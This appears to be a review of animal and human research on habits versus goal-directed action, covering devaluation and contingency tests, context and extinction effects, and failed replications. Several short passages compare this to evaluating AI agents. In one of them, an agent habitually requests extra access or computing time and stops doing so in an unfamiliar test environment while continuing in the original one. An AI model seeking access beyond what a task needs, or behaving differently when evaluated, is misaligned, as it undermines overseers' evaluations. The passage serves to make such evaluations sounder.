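If AI agents are at all similar, the number of times an agent has requested extra computing time would be a poor guide to whether the request has become a routine. It might matter more whether the request had helped every time a certain kind of job came up.

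### Silencing the parts of the brain that support habits

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse may no longer know that the lever produces that food, or it may still know this but not be using the knowledge. Brain studies can help distinguish these possibilities, but the timing of the intervention is crucial.

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau reported in 2003 that rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, a small area near the front of the brain, remained sensitive to devaluation after overtraining, whereas undamaged rats did not. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine reported a similar result in 2004 for damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure, in rats trained on an interval schedule. In both studies the researchers damaged the brain before training, so the rats may never have formed a habit, although people sometimes describe them as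 overtrained rats that became goal-directed again. The experiments show that these regions are needed for a habit to develop or to control behaviour, but they don't show what happens to a rat's knowledge of the goal once a habit exists.

To answer that, an experimenter has to let the habit form and then interfere with it. Coutureau and Killcross did this in a companion study by temporarily silencing the infralimbic cortex of rats that were already overtrained. The rats' pressing became sensitive to devaluation again.

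Manusky and colleagues did the same for the dorsolateral striatum in mice. Before training, they injected the region with a virus that makes brain cells less active in response to a particular drug. Other mice received a control virus without this effect. The researchers gave all the mice the drug, but only before the tests, so the region worked normally during training. Overtrained mice with the control virus pressed about equally for the valued and the devalued flavour. Those with a suppressed striatum pressed less for the devalued one, as mice with little training did.

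These mice pressed less for chocolate after drinking their fill of it. The test was in extinction, with no chocolate delivered, so their knowledge that the lever gave chocolate must have survived all seven days of training. The habit had stopped that knowledge from affecting their pressing without removing it.

The infralimbic cortex seems to matter for behaviour that an animal has practised extensively, whether or not that behaviour is a habit. Bouton describes an experiment in which his laboratory silenced the region in rats that had practised one response for a long time and another for much less. Silencing reduced the well-practised response but did not affect the less-practised one. This would be expected if only the well-practised response had become a habit, but the devaluation test showed that both responses were goal-directed.

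### Surprising outcomes

The well-practised response in that experiment was goal-directed, although the same amount of training had produced a habit before. Bouton and his colleagues traced the difference to the schedule of sessions. Near the end of training on the old response, they had started teaching the rats the newer one in a different box, on alternate days. When they left out the newer response, or began teaching it only after training on the old one had finished, the old response was a habit. The newer response itself was not necessary, because free pellets given in the other box during the same period also made the old response goal-directed again.

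A more direct experiment changed the reward. Rats pressed a lever for either grain or sugar pellets for weeks, until pressing became a habit. Half of them then had a single session in which the lever produced the other kind of pellet. When the researchers devalued the original pellet, these rats pressed less, while the rats that had not had that session kept pressing.

A surprise unrelated to the lever can also end the resistance. In another experiment, overtrained rats had an aversion to the pellet they had earned. Giving them a different pellet in the home cage for half an hour just before the test made them press less for the devalued one. Bouton thinks that an unexpected food may restore the animal's attention to whatever it does to get food. Alternatively, the surprise may act like a change of context.

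This result complicates satiety tests, because they begin with a meal. If the meal is unexpected, it might turn a habit back into a goal-directed action just before the test. This clearly doesn't always happen, since the overtrained mice and the cued rats working for sugar stayed insensitive after their meals. However, the animals in both studies had already had some experience of the foods. Bouton also suggests that some studies may have failed to find habits in overtrained people because something in the procedure switched the habits off.

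He gives an everyday example of such a switch. He was once driving to his laboratory when he realised that it was Sunday and that he had meant to go to the grocery store. He then had no difficulty driving to the store instead.

### A change of context

Habits also lose their resistance to devaluation when the animal is in a different place. In Bouton's laboratory, a *context* is a set of Skinner boxes with its own smell, appearance and floor, in its own part of the building. In one experiment, rats had a little lever training in context A, enough to establish a goal-directed action, and then much more in context B. The researchers gave them an aversion to the pellets in both contexts. The aversion reduced pressing in A but not in B.

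This result might just mean that the rats remembered context A as a place for goal-directed pressing. A second experiment therefore tested them in context C, where they had never pressed the lever. The aversion reduced their pressing there too. The control rats were also moved to context C, so the move itself can't explain the difference between the groups. Unlike the habit, goal-directed control had carried over to a new place.

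Bouton thinks this arrangement is useful to the animal. In a familiar place it can rely on what has worked before, but in a new one it doesn't yet know what its actions will produce, so it makes sense to pay attention to their results.

An experimenter who tests an animal in an unfamiliar box might therefore conclude that it has no habit, when the habit would return in the old box. An evaluation of an AI agent could go wrong in the same way. An agent that learned to request extra access in one software environment may stop when evaluators make that access useless in a very different one, but still request it in the original environment. Results from rats don't show that this will happen, but evaluators can guard against it by including a test in the original environment.

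### Suppression and erasure

Extinction is the most obvious way to end a habit. If pressing the lever no longer produces pellets, the rat eventually stops. We cannot tell from this whether the habit has gone, or whether the response becomes goal-directed before it disappears.

There is some evidence that it does become goal-directed. In Bouton's experiments, overtrained rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than their controls while their pressing was dying out. But this always took place in a different context from training, and the change of context could have restored goal-directed control without any help from extinction. (On one theory, which treats a habit as a fixed sequence of movements, extinction alone should do it, because the sequence breaks up when it stops paying.)

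The researchers trained the rats in context A, then let them press without reward in context B until they had almost stopped. When the rats returned to A, they started pressing again, an effect psychologists call *renewal*. Among rats that had originally had only a little training, those with the aversion pressed less than the controls. The aversion made no difference among overtrained rats, which suggests that their renewed pressing was still habitual despite the long period without reward.

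Extinction had therefore suppressed the habit in context B without erasing it. When the researchers tested overtrained rats in context C, pressing also returned, but this time the aversion reduced it. The same training history could produce no pressing, habitual pressing or goal-directed pressing, depending on where the rat was.

An extinguished response can also return after time passes, which psychologists call *spontaneous recovery*, or after the animal gets a few free pellets. The original learning must therefore at least partly survive extinction. Extinction seems to add new learning, roughly that pressing does not produce food here, which interferes with the older learning and depends more heavily on the context. Bouton notes that punishment works in a similar way. A rat that has stopped pressing because of electric shocks may start again after some time or when it moves to another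 box.

He argues that habit suppresses goal-directed control much as extinction suppresses a learned response. The animal first learns that pressing produces pellets. With enough practice it also learns to press whenever it is in the box, which suppresses its use of the earlier knowledge. Because the later learning is tied to its context, the animal can use the earlier knowledge again elsewhere. Experiments with changes of context support the comparison directly, but spontaneous recovery supports it only by analogy, since it shows an extinguished response returning with time, not a habit becoming goal-directed.

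Omar Perez and Dickinson describe the change differently. According to Bouton, their recent mathematical model assumes that learning a habit erases the knowledge behind the goal-directed action. The model would need substantial changes to explain why one surprising session or a move to another box can bring that knowledge back. The results from the silenced mice are also hard for the model to explain, and they provide useful independent evidence because most of the experiments on surprise and context come from Bouton's own laboratory. Bouton limits his claims about the permanence of habits to his own animals and methods.

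Some habits may be very hard to break even if goal knowledge survives. Bouton raises this possibility for addiction, where a person may know that a drug no longer does them any good. He suggests that the switch between habit and goal-directed control may become "sticky", so that events that normally restore goal-directed control fail to do so. He also notes that some researchers give goal-directed choice, rather than habit, a major role in addiction.

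## Degrading the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation, the companion test to outcome devaluation, leaves the pellets as good as ever but makes pressing for them pointless. The *contingency* between an action and an outcome is the difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Acting makes the outcome more likely when the contingency is positive and less likely when it is negative. When the contingency is zero, acting does not change the likelihood of the outcome.

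Suppose an experimenter divides each session into seconds. In training, the rat has a 0.05 chance of getting a pellet in a second when it presses, and no chance in a second when it doesn't. The contingency is the difference between these probabilities, 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with a probability of 0.05 in seconds without a press too. This reduces the contingency to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, though a press is still as likely to produce a pellet as before.

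The table gives the average pellets per minute under these two rules and under a third, in which pellets arrive only in seconds without a press.

| Rule | Contingency | Rat presses in half of all seconds | Rat never presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets only for pressing | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pellets equally likely either way | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pellets only for not pressing | −0.05 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

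At zero contingency, the rat that presses half the time still earns 1.5 pellets a minute by pressing and gets another 1.5 free. Under Thorndike's theory, it should therefore keep pressing, whereas a goal-directed rat should slow down. But slowing down would save only effort, so a rat that keeps pressing loses little.

### Hammond's experiment

Setting a contingency exactly is difficult because it can change with how fast the animal presses. On the interval schedule in the earlier example, a rat that presses twice a minute gets a pellet for every second press, but a rat that presses 40 times a minute gets one for only about one press in 20.

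Adding free pellets from a separate timer doesn't solve the problem, because pressing still raises the chance of getting a pellet. Suppose the timer has a 0.05 chance of delivering a pellet each second, and each press keeps its own 0.05 chance. The chance of getting at least one pellet is nearly 0.10 in a second with a press and 0.05 in a second without one.

In *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free‐Operant Behavior*, Hammond (1980) avoided both difficulties by setting the two probabilities separately, second by second. Fifty-seven rats learned to press a lever for water on a high positive contingency, then moved to one that was less positive, zero or negative. They pressed less when the contingency fell. At zero contingency, a press was still as likely to produce water as it had been in training, so Hammond concluded that the decline was not extinction.

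The decline could still have had other causes. Free water makes a rat less thirsty, and drinking it takes time the rat could have spent pressing. A stimulus-response theorist could also argue that free water rewards whatever the rat is doing when the water arrives, such as waiting by the spout, and that these other activities gradually replace pressing.

### Giving away one of two foods

Using a second action and a second food helps to rule out these explanations. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, describe an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one of which earned sugar and the other food pellets. The researchers then made one food equally likely to arrive whether or not the rats performed the action that had earned it. The rats performed that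 action less, but did not reduce the other.

Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, used the same design with two levers, one for grain pellets and one for chocolate-flavoured pellets. The rats worked on each lever in a separate daily session, with the probabilities from the worked example. Half of the rats got free grain pellets and half got free chocolate-flavoured ones.

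A rat in the second half got free chocolate at the same rate in both sessions. When only the chocolate lever was available, chocolate was equally likely whether or not the rat pressed, so the contingency was zero. When only the grain lever was available, grain still arrived only if the rat pressed, so the contingency for that lever was still 0.05.

If free food reduced pressing only by filling the rat up, keeping it busy eating or rewarding it for waiting by the tray, it should have reduced pressing on both levers, not on the chocolate lever in particular. *Controlling one's world*, a study of marmosets working for fruit juice, also controls for any effect of satiety by giving the other juice free in the comparison session.

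The sessions still differ because the rat's earned and free pellets are both chocolate in the chocolate-lever session, so it may tire of that flavour in particular. Letting the rat choose between the levers later, with no food beforehand, reduces this problem.

The experimenter can also weaken a contingency without removing it. In another marmoset study, *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, juice arrived in 10% of the seconds when the animal responded and 5% of the seconds when it didn't. The contingency, which is the difference between these probabilities, was only 0.05, but responding still doubled the chance of juice. An animal that keeps responding under this rule may want more juice, so its persistence is weak evidence of a habit.

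### Omission training

*Omission training* goes further by making the action cancel or delay a reward that would otherwise arrive. The contingency becomes negative, so an animal that keeps responding loses food as well as wasting effort.

Manusky and colleagues gave head-fixed mice a test of this kind. For an hour, a drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the wait, so a mouse that left the lever alone could get about three drinks a minute. Only the overtrained mice kept pressing at a high rate. They licked about as often as the mice with less training, which the researchers take as a sign that a difference in drinking did not cause the difference in pressing.

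However, a mouse that presses at least once every 20 seconds never gets a drink, so it can't learn that waiting brings one. For that mouse, the omission test is the same as extinction. If the overtrained mice pressed more steadily at the start of the test, they may have had less opportunity to learn the new rule.

Molinero and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 experiments with people by rewarding some presses throughout. Participants saw a shape on a screen for two minutes at a time and could press a key to earn coins. In training, they won coins in 60% of the seconds in which they pressed, and never otherwise. In the test, pressing still paid 60% of the time, but not pressing paid 90% of the time, so the contingency fell from 0.6 to −0.3. Someone who never pressed during a test block could expect 108 rewards, compared with 72 for someone who pressed every second.

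In the first experiment, 50 students practised one response for 24 blocks over three days and another for only six. By the end of training, they pressed in about 90% of seconds for both responses. In the test, this fell to 38% for the overtrained response and 36% for the other, so four times as much practice made no detectable difference. The other two experiments also found no effect of overtraining. Molinero and colleagues had preregistered their plans, so they could not have chosen the analysis to suit the result.

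The students may have found it easier to adjust because their instructions said that coins could arrive without a response. They had also met a reversed contingency with a third shape on the first day. The second experiment had no third shape, and people in its tests still pressed in about 62% of seconds. The comparison is across separate experiments, but it suggests that people notice a reversal more readily if they have seen one before.

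### Slow change and slow learning

An animal has to learn the new contingency from experience, usually while it is still performing the action. This is the main difference from outcome devaluation, where the test gives the animal no new information about pressing. A rat that still presses after contingency degradation may not yet know that pressing has become pointless, whereas one that still presses after devaluation has failed to use something it should already know, if it has learned the food's new value.

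Frequent pressing makes it harder for a rat to learn that the experimenter has set the contingency to zero, because food still regularly follows pressing. If a rat presses at random in half of all seconds, about three-quarters of its free pellets will arrive within two seconds of a press, and it might easily mistake them for pellets it had earned.

Halbout and colleagues found that this learning can be slow. Before training, they gave ten of their 30 rats harmless salt-water injections and the rest one of two doses of cocaine. All three groups passed a devaluation test. The researchers then degraded the link between one lever and its outcome. After five days, no group reliably preferred the lever that still affected whether its outcome arrived. After ten days, the cocaine-treated rats preferred that lever, but the rats given salt water still did not.

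Halbout and colleagues think the ordinary rats were learning more slowly than the cocaine-treated ones. Based on the contingency test alone, they would seem more habitual, but earlier studies had found that cocaine promotes habits. Other laboratories have also needed many sessions, and the two kinds of pellet in this experiment were very similar. The experiment had only ten ordinary rats, so it could also have missed a small preference.

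The procedure can also fail to detect a habit. Bouton's experiments showed that an unexpected food can make a habit goal-directed again. Free pellets at unexpected moments might do the same, so an animal that had a habit before the procedure could appear goal-directed in the test.

In studies of people, researchers can ask participants what they think their responses do. In the first experiment by Molinero and colleagues, students rated the effect of pressing on a scale from −100 (it prevented the reward) to 100 (it produced the reward). Their average ratings fell from about 46 in training to between −26 and −29 in the final tests, but individuals differed widely. Some of those who kept pressing may not have noticed the change.

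It is harder to attribute persistence to slow learning when someone describes the contingency correctly but keeps responding. Molinero and colleagues cite a study in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder knew as well as healthy participants how their actions affected the outcome, but responded more often than healthy participants when the effect was weak.

### Testing without free food

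Free food can mask what an animal has learned while the food is still arriving, because a pellet can prompt a rat to perform the action that usually earns that kind of pellet. Free chocolate may therefore encourage a rat to press the chocolate lever even as it learns that pressing doesn't affect whether chocolate arrives. In Halbout and colleagues' degradation sessions, pressing declined on both levers, with no reliable difference between them.

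They therefore relied on an extinction test. For five minutes, both levers were available and the rats received no pellets, earned or free. This removed the prompting effect, and the rats were equally hungry whichever lever they chose, so any preference had to come from what they had already learned.

The test cannot show whether a rat with no preference has a habit or needs more time to learn. Repeating the test after further training, as Halbout and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two, because a slow learner should eventually change its behavior and a rat with a persistent habit should not. A comparison group with less practice also shows whether animals can learn the new contingency in the time available.

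### Different procedures with the same name

Some researchers use "contingency degradation" for procedures in which the action stops being rewarded. *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood* describes a version in which responses earned nothing and free pellets arrived at the rate the animal had previously earned them. Only about 7% of pellets arrived within two seconds of a response. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, a 2026 study of mice, pellets also arrived regardless of what the mice did.

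These procedures bring the contingency to about zero, but they also make rewarded responses rare. A decline in responding is therefore less informative than in Hammond's experiment, because a stimulus-response theorist would also expect an unrewarded response to fade.

The term "contingency degradation" can also cover a change in value. In another 2026 study, *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking*, rats could press a lever to turn on a light that showed which of two other levers would currently produce food. In one test, pressing turned on a different light that gave no information. The paper lists this test under contingency degradation but also calls it a devaluation procedure. The second description fits better because pressing still produced a light, but not a useful one.

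Whether a change counts as devaluation or degradation can depend on which outcome the experimenter has in mind. In *Differentiating neural systems mediating the acquisition vs. expression of goal-directed and habitual*, Liljeholm, Dunne and O'Doherty paid people to keep a set of beakers filled, then changed the rules so that one beaker could stay empty without losing them money. Pressing the right keys still refilled that beaker, but doing so no longer helped people earn money. The change therefore devalued the full beaker, and it also broke the link between pressing those keys and the more distant outcome, money.

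An AI agent's requests for computing time have the same two steps. Under degradation, the extra time would arrive whether or not the agent asked for it, and under devaluation, the extra time would not help with the job.

### When the two tests disagree

Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can impair performance on one test but not the other. Griffiths and colleagues report that rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, are less able to cut back on an action after its outcome has lost value, but still adjust when one action's contingency falls. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that this region allows changes in value to affect what the animal does, rather than storing what an action causes.

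Damage to the hippocampus, a region better known for its role in memory, can make rats insensitive to changes in the link between action and outcome. In *The Role of the Hippocampus in Instrumental Conditioning*, Corbit and Balleine (2000) found that degrading one contingency did not affect the choices of rats with this damage that had learned to press two levers. Corbit, Ostlund and Balleine (2002), in *Sensitivity to Instrumental Contingency Degradation Is Mediated by the Entorhinal Cortex*, later traced this sensitivity to the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and its connections through the hippocampus. According to Molinero and colleagues, rats with damage to hippocampal structures can still respond normally to devaluation.

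The opposite effects of these two kinds of damage suggest that the tests depend on partly different abilities. If one test were simply harder, brain damage should always impair performance on that test first. The tests also overlap, since damage to the basolateral amygdala, which helps link a food's features to its value, can impair performance on both.

Schreiner, Renteria and Gremel (2019), in *Fractionating the all or none definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, point out that the original definition of goal-directed control required sensitivity to both value and contingency. Liljeholm and colleagues define habit by insensitivity to both. An animal sensitive to only one therefore meets neither definition. Schreiner and colleagues recommend limiting conclusions to the change the experimenter made.

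If a rat passes the devaluation test but fails the contingency test, the food's current value affects its pressing. Failing the contingency test doesn't show that the pressing is a habit, because the rat may want the food and still believe that pressing produces it. If a rat fails the devaluation test but passes the contingency test, its pressing depends on whether pressing makes food more likely. It may not have learned that the food is now worth less, like the rats that had to taste the food again after their illness, or it may be unable to use that knowledge.

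Failing both tests is stronger evidence of habit than failing one, especially if less-trained animals pass both under the same conditions. The mice in the study by Manusky and colleagues showed this pattern. The overtrained mice may have failed the omission test because they had too little chance to learn the new rule, but this can't explain why they also ignored devaluation, since that test did not require them to learn a new rule about the lever.

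## Testing for habits in people and avoiding false findings

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty published the first experiment in which longer training made people keep working for a food even though they had just eaten their fill of it. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), Tricomi's 31 participants pressed keys in a brain scanner to earn M&Ms or Fritos corn chips. An abstract picture on the screen signalled which snack they could earn, and each picture was paired with a particular key. The rewards came on an interval schedule, which favours habits in rats.

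Sixteen people trained on one day and 15 trained on three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the keys for an extinction test. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. Activity in the posterior putamen, a brain region associated with habits, had increased over training, though de Wit and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this increase was related to the persistent pressing.

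This result was expected from the rat experiments, but it came from a study with only about 15 people in each group. Other researchers have since tried several times to repeat it, without success.

### Five attempts to produce habits by overtraining

De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, each comparing less training with more. In the first, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to cancel an electric shock to the wrist on the same side. One group had two practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students they had done so, and showed both signals again without delivering any shocks. The students' response rate fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 points for the other. This pattern did not reliably differ between the two groups.

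The signals for the two wrists appeared on opposite sides of the screen, so a student could have passed the test by ignoring one side. Two practice trials may also have been too few to learn the task properly. The second experiment, with 72 people, therefore put both signals in the middle of the screen and gave three groups 4, 48 or 96 trials with each. Participants responded to avoid a loud noise in one ear or the other, and the experimenters devalued one outcome by removing an earphone. Responding fell by 79 points for that ear and did not fall for the other. The difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062), but it did not fit a habit that grows with training, since people with 96 trials were about as sensitive to devaluation as those with four.

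In the third experiment, 43 people in Amsterdam learned which of two keys earned a coin when each of four symbols appeared. They practised two symbols 160 times over three days and the other two 32 times on the last day. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash, after which pressing for certain coins would lose points. The symbols now appeared for only a second each, which should have made it harder to hold back a habitual response. People did about as well with the symbols they had practised for three days as with those they had practised for one.

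The last two experiments repeated the 2009 study outside a scanner, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam, where salty popcorn replaced the Fritos. During training, the one-day group pressed an average of 1,897 times in New York and 2,105 in Amsterdam, while the three-day group pressed 8,642 and 11,407 times. In both cities, both groups pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, relative to the other snack, and extra training had no detectable effect on this difference. De Wit and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the same data. In each city, the results were nearly four times as probable if extra training made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence against an effect.

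The participants still pressed for the devalued snacks some of the time, and de Wit and colleagues accept that some of this pressing could have been habit. Three days may also be too short to build a strong habit. They cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new everyday habit, ranging from 18 to 254.

The instructions also differed. De Wit and colleagues told participants at the start of every training day that they did not have to keep pressing if they no longer wanted the food. Tricomi and her colleagues said this only on the first day, so their one-day group heard it on the day of the test and their three-day group heard it two days earlier. If some people in the three-day group had forgotten it, they might have kept pressing because they thought they were supposed to. De Wit and colleagues suspect the difference was minor, but the original results could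 reflect either forgotten instructions or habit.

### Habits after one day, or snacks that people still wanted

Another possible reason for the failures was that lying in a noisy scanner is stressful, and stress might weaken deliberate control. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe two later attempts that bear on this explanation. Pool and colleagues repeated the experiment at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues repeated it with the scanner in 2023. Neither team found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day.

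Both teams then sorted participants into clusters by how much their pressing had changed after the meal, and found that most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues report in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that this was about two thirds of the sample in the multi-laboratory study. The remaining third had reduced their pressing enough to make the average look goal-directed. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task produced habits so readily that many people had formed one within a day, leaving little room for further training to have an effect.

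Vázquez-Millán and colleagues find this hard to believe. If repetition builds habits, a habit should be weaker after one day of practice than after three, and a good test should detect the difference. They think many participants were still pressing because they wanted the snack.

A full stomach gives participants only a weak reason to stop pressing for food. They know that nobody will make them eat what they earn, so they may save it for later. They may believe that a high score counts as doing well, or press because there is nothing else to do. Some may also stop eating before they are full because they are embarrassed to eat more in front of a researcher or want to go home. All of these people would look habitual in the test.

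Eder and Dignath raise a similar problem with an experiment in which smokers had a cigarette before the test. The smokers' craving fell, but they still made more than 40% of their responses for cigarettes. A regular smoker knows the craving will return, so another cigarette is still worth earning.

An earlier study by Eder and Dignath shows that even the way people collect the reward can affect the results. They taught people that certain symbols signalled red or yellow lemonade, and separately taught them to press a different key to earn each one. Seeing a symbol then made people press more for the matching drink. Next, the researchers made one lemonade taste bad. When people had to drink what they earned straight after each block of the test, the symbol for that lemonade no longer increased pressing. When they could take their earnings home in bottles, the symbol's effect disappeared in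 the first block but returned in the second.

### Replacing snacks with money

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested their explanation with a reward they could turn into a loss. Students in Málaga pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to a final payment of up to €15. One group completed two blocks of training in one day, and the other completed 12 over three days. Students then read about a crisis, after which one of the two rewards would reduce their money. The test followed immediately, in extinction. The researchers excluded 16 of the 123 students because they had not learned which picture went with which reward.

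Among the remaining 107 people, the amount of training made no reliable difference to how much they reduced their pressing for the devalued reward. The researchers had predicted a single goal-directed cluster but found two. This time, however, the 71 people who had clearly adjusted outnumbered the 36 who had adjusted less, and most of those 36 had still reduced their pressing somewhat.

The three-day group was also more likely to adjust, with 40 of its 52 members in the more sensitive cluster, compared with 31 of 55 in the one-day group. If training had strengthened habits, the three-day group should have been less likely to adjust. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people with more practice understood the task better and were less confused by the announcement.

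That comparison is less secure than it looks, because of how the researchers measured adjustment. Their index is:

change in pressing for the valued reward − change in pressing for the devalued reward

Suppose a student presses three times a second for both gold and diamonds, then stops pressing for gold when it loses its value but keeps pressing for diamonds at the same rate. The score is 0 − (−3) = 3. A student who presses once every five seconds and makes the same change scores only 0.2, close to the score of someone who changed nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people in their less sensitive cluster who had never pressed for the devalued reward during the test. The index likewise inflates the scores of fast pressers. The three-day group pressed faster overall, so its speed could have moved some of its members into the more sensitive cluster.

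Their explanation also predicts that people who still liked the devalued reward would adjust less. This held in their own experiment, where the devaluation's effect on liking had a correlation of 0.32 with its effect on pressing. When they reanalysed the snack experiments, the correlation was 0.20 in the data from Pool and colleagues and 0.28 in the data from Gera and colleagues. A fall in hunger did not predict a fall in pressing, so adjustment seems to depend on liking the particular snack less, not just on being full.

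These correlations are modest, and the researchers had not planned the analyses. Weak devaluation therefore accounts for some of the differences between people, but there isn't enough evidence that it accounts for most of them. A single rating of how much someone likes a snack is a crude measure, though, so the true relationship could be stronger. The experiment also had no group that earned snacks and then filled up on them, so the drop in insensitive people from a majority to a minority could be partly due to the use of money or explicit instructions.

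### Stress and a drink that tastes bad

An influential experiment by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf in 2010 seemed to show that stress makes people fall back on habits. Participants learned to choose symbols that delivered chocolate milk or orange juice, then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Afterwards, unstressed participants chose the drink that matched the food they had eaten less often, but those who had been through a stressful procedure chose both drinks equally often.

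In 2023, Buabang, Boddez, Wolf and colleagues reported a version with stronger devaluation in *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress*. They mixed one of the drinks with Tween 20, a colourless, odourless substance that tastes bad. Half the participants then held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while an experimenter watched and filmed them. The other half used warm water without an audience. Everyone drank more of both drinks during the 20-minute wait for stress hormones to peak. By then, the average desire for the spoiled drink had fallen from 79 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100.

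In the extinction test, people chose the symbol for the spoiled drink 62% of the time and the symbol for the other drink 72% of the time. Stress made no reliable difference. When the drinks were served again, the figures were 60% and 73%, which confirms that people were avoiding the bad taste, though far from completely.

Buabang and colleagues suggest that the stressed people in the 2010 study had a different goal. Someone who is upset might want a sweet drink for comfort, even after a lot of chocolate pudding, but a drink that tastes bad would be little comfort. They note that they did not test this directly. They also did not compare a full stomach with a bad taste in the same experiment, and their participants tasted the bad drink again after the stress. They analysed 68 of the 158 participants, excluding those who did not like the drinks enough or had not learned to choose them. With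 34 people in each condition, they could have missed a small effect of stress. Still, if stress simply switched people to habits, the taste of the drink should not have mattered.

### Not knowing what an action earns

A person can also fail a devaluation test because they do not know which action leads to which outcome. De Wit and colleagues think this may explain some findings about obsessive-compulsive disorder. In earlier research, patients did worse than other people on a test like the one with coins, and researchers often interpreted this as a tendency to form habits. But the patients' errors were related to how poorly they knew which response earned which outcome, not to how well they knew which response went with which signal. De Wit and colleagues therefore suspect that the patients have weaker goal-directed control rather than stronger habits.

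Misunderstood instructions can have the same effect. In the coin experiment, six of the 43 participants seemed to have misunderstood the task, since they responded more for worthless coins than for valuable ones or did not respond for valuable ones at all. Removing them did not change the result, but in a small study a few such participants could easily produce what looks like evidence of habit.

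### Tests that leave little time to think

Many researchers think that people do form habits in the laboratory but suppress them when they have time to think. If so, hurrying people should reveal the habits. Watson and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Hardwick and colleagues taught people to press a different key for each of four symbols. Some practised only until they could do it reliably, while others completed 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys between two symbols.

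People with four days of practice tended to press the old key if they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response. With more time, they pressed the new one. People with little practice did not make this mistake even when hurried. After more practice, therefore, the old response came to mind quickly, and people needed a little longer to replace it with the correct one.

This is good evidence that training strengthens a link between a signal and a response, but it is not a devaluation test, because the participants still wanted to be correct and the correct key had changed. An experiment by Luque and colleagues (2020) comes closer. People earned diamonds of different colours, and a change in the diamonds' value sometimes meant they should switch from the response they had practised. After three days of training, but not after one, they were slower when they had to switch. They rarely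 pressed the wrong key, so a count of errors alone would have missed the effect. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, the slowing appeared only under time pressure.

Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the coin experiment by de Wit and colleagues was also fast. Watson and colleagues point out that in most devaluation experiments, each response earns its own outcome, which makes it easy to learn what each response is for. In the experiments by Hardwick and Luque, several responses led to the same outcome, such as the word "correct" or a blue diamond. This may have slowed learning about outcomes and given the links between signals and responses more influence. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues add that participants in these two experiments had to make a different response, whereas those in the snack experiments only had to hold back. Habit may interfere more with choosing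 a new response than with deciding whether to respond.

Some researchers have avoided the problem of short training by using habits that people already have. In a 2020 study by Ceceli and colleagues, people pressed a key when they saw one colour and held back when they saw another. They found it easier to hold back for red than for green, presumably because of years of experience with traffic lights. But the extra difficulty with green disappeared when the researchers gave them clear feedback and rewarded correct responses.

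Wood and Mitchell found in *Action Slips* (2025) that slips under time pressure need not come from long practice. They taught students to move a joystick one way when the screen turned green, to earn points towards jellybeans, and the other way when it turned blue, to earn points towards Pringles. In the test, the students saw a picture of the food they could earn points towards. They were supposed to make the movement for that food when the screen changed colour, whichever colour it turned. They made more mistakes when the colour had previously gone with the opposite movement.

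If repetition caused these mistakes, people with more practice should have made more of them. Wood and Mitchell compared 66 students who had 240 training trials with 66 who had 24, and found no reliable difference in the effect of the colour. The students with 24 trials made the mistakes only when the screen changed soon after the picture appeared. Few theorists would call a response repeated 24 times a well-established habit, so researchers who find such mistakes also need to show that they increase with training, as Hardwick did.

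In another experiment, Wood and Mitchell showed both foods before each response, with a cross through the one worth nothing. The colour of the screen no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.078). This result is inconclusive because the Bayes factor only slightly favoured no effect, and because they had also added a leaderboard, which might have made people try harder.

### Stale popcorn and hidden goals

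The best-known example of a habit outside the laboratory comes from a 2011 study by Neal and colleagues. As de Wit and colleagues describe it, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. The usual explanation is that being in a cinema triggers eating, whatever the popcorn tastes like. Rats' habits can depend on their surroundings in much the same way.

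Jan De Houwer offers another explanation, which Watson and colleagues discuss. Regular cinemagoers may feel that a film is incomplete without popcorn, even stale popcorn. They would then eat it for the sake of the evening out, a reason they wouldn't have in a meeting room. Both explanations predict that changing the room will remove the effect, so the change doesn't settle which is right.

De Houwer's view is part of a wider argument that apparent habits often serve goals the experimenter has overlooked. Agnes Moors, who worked on the study of stress and spoiled drinks, has argued that people usually have several goals at once, so an action can still serve one goal after it stops serving another.

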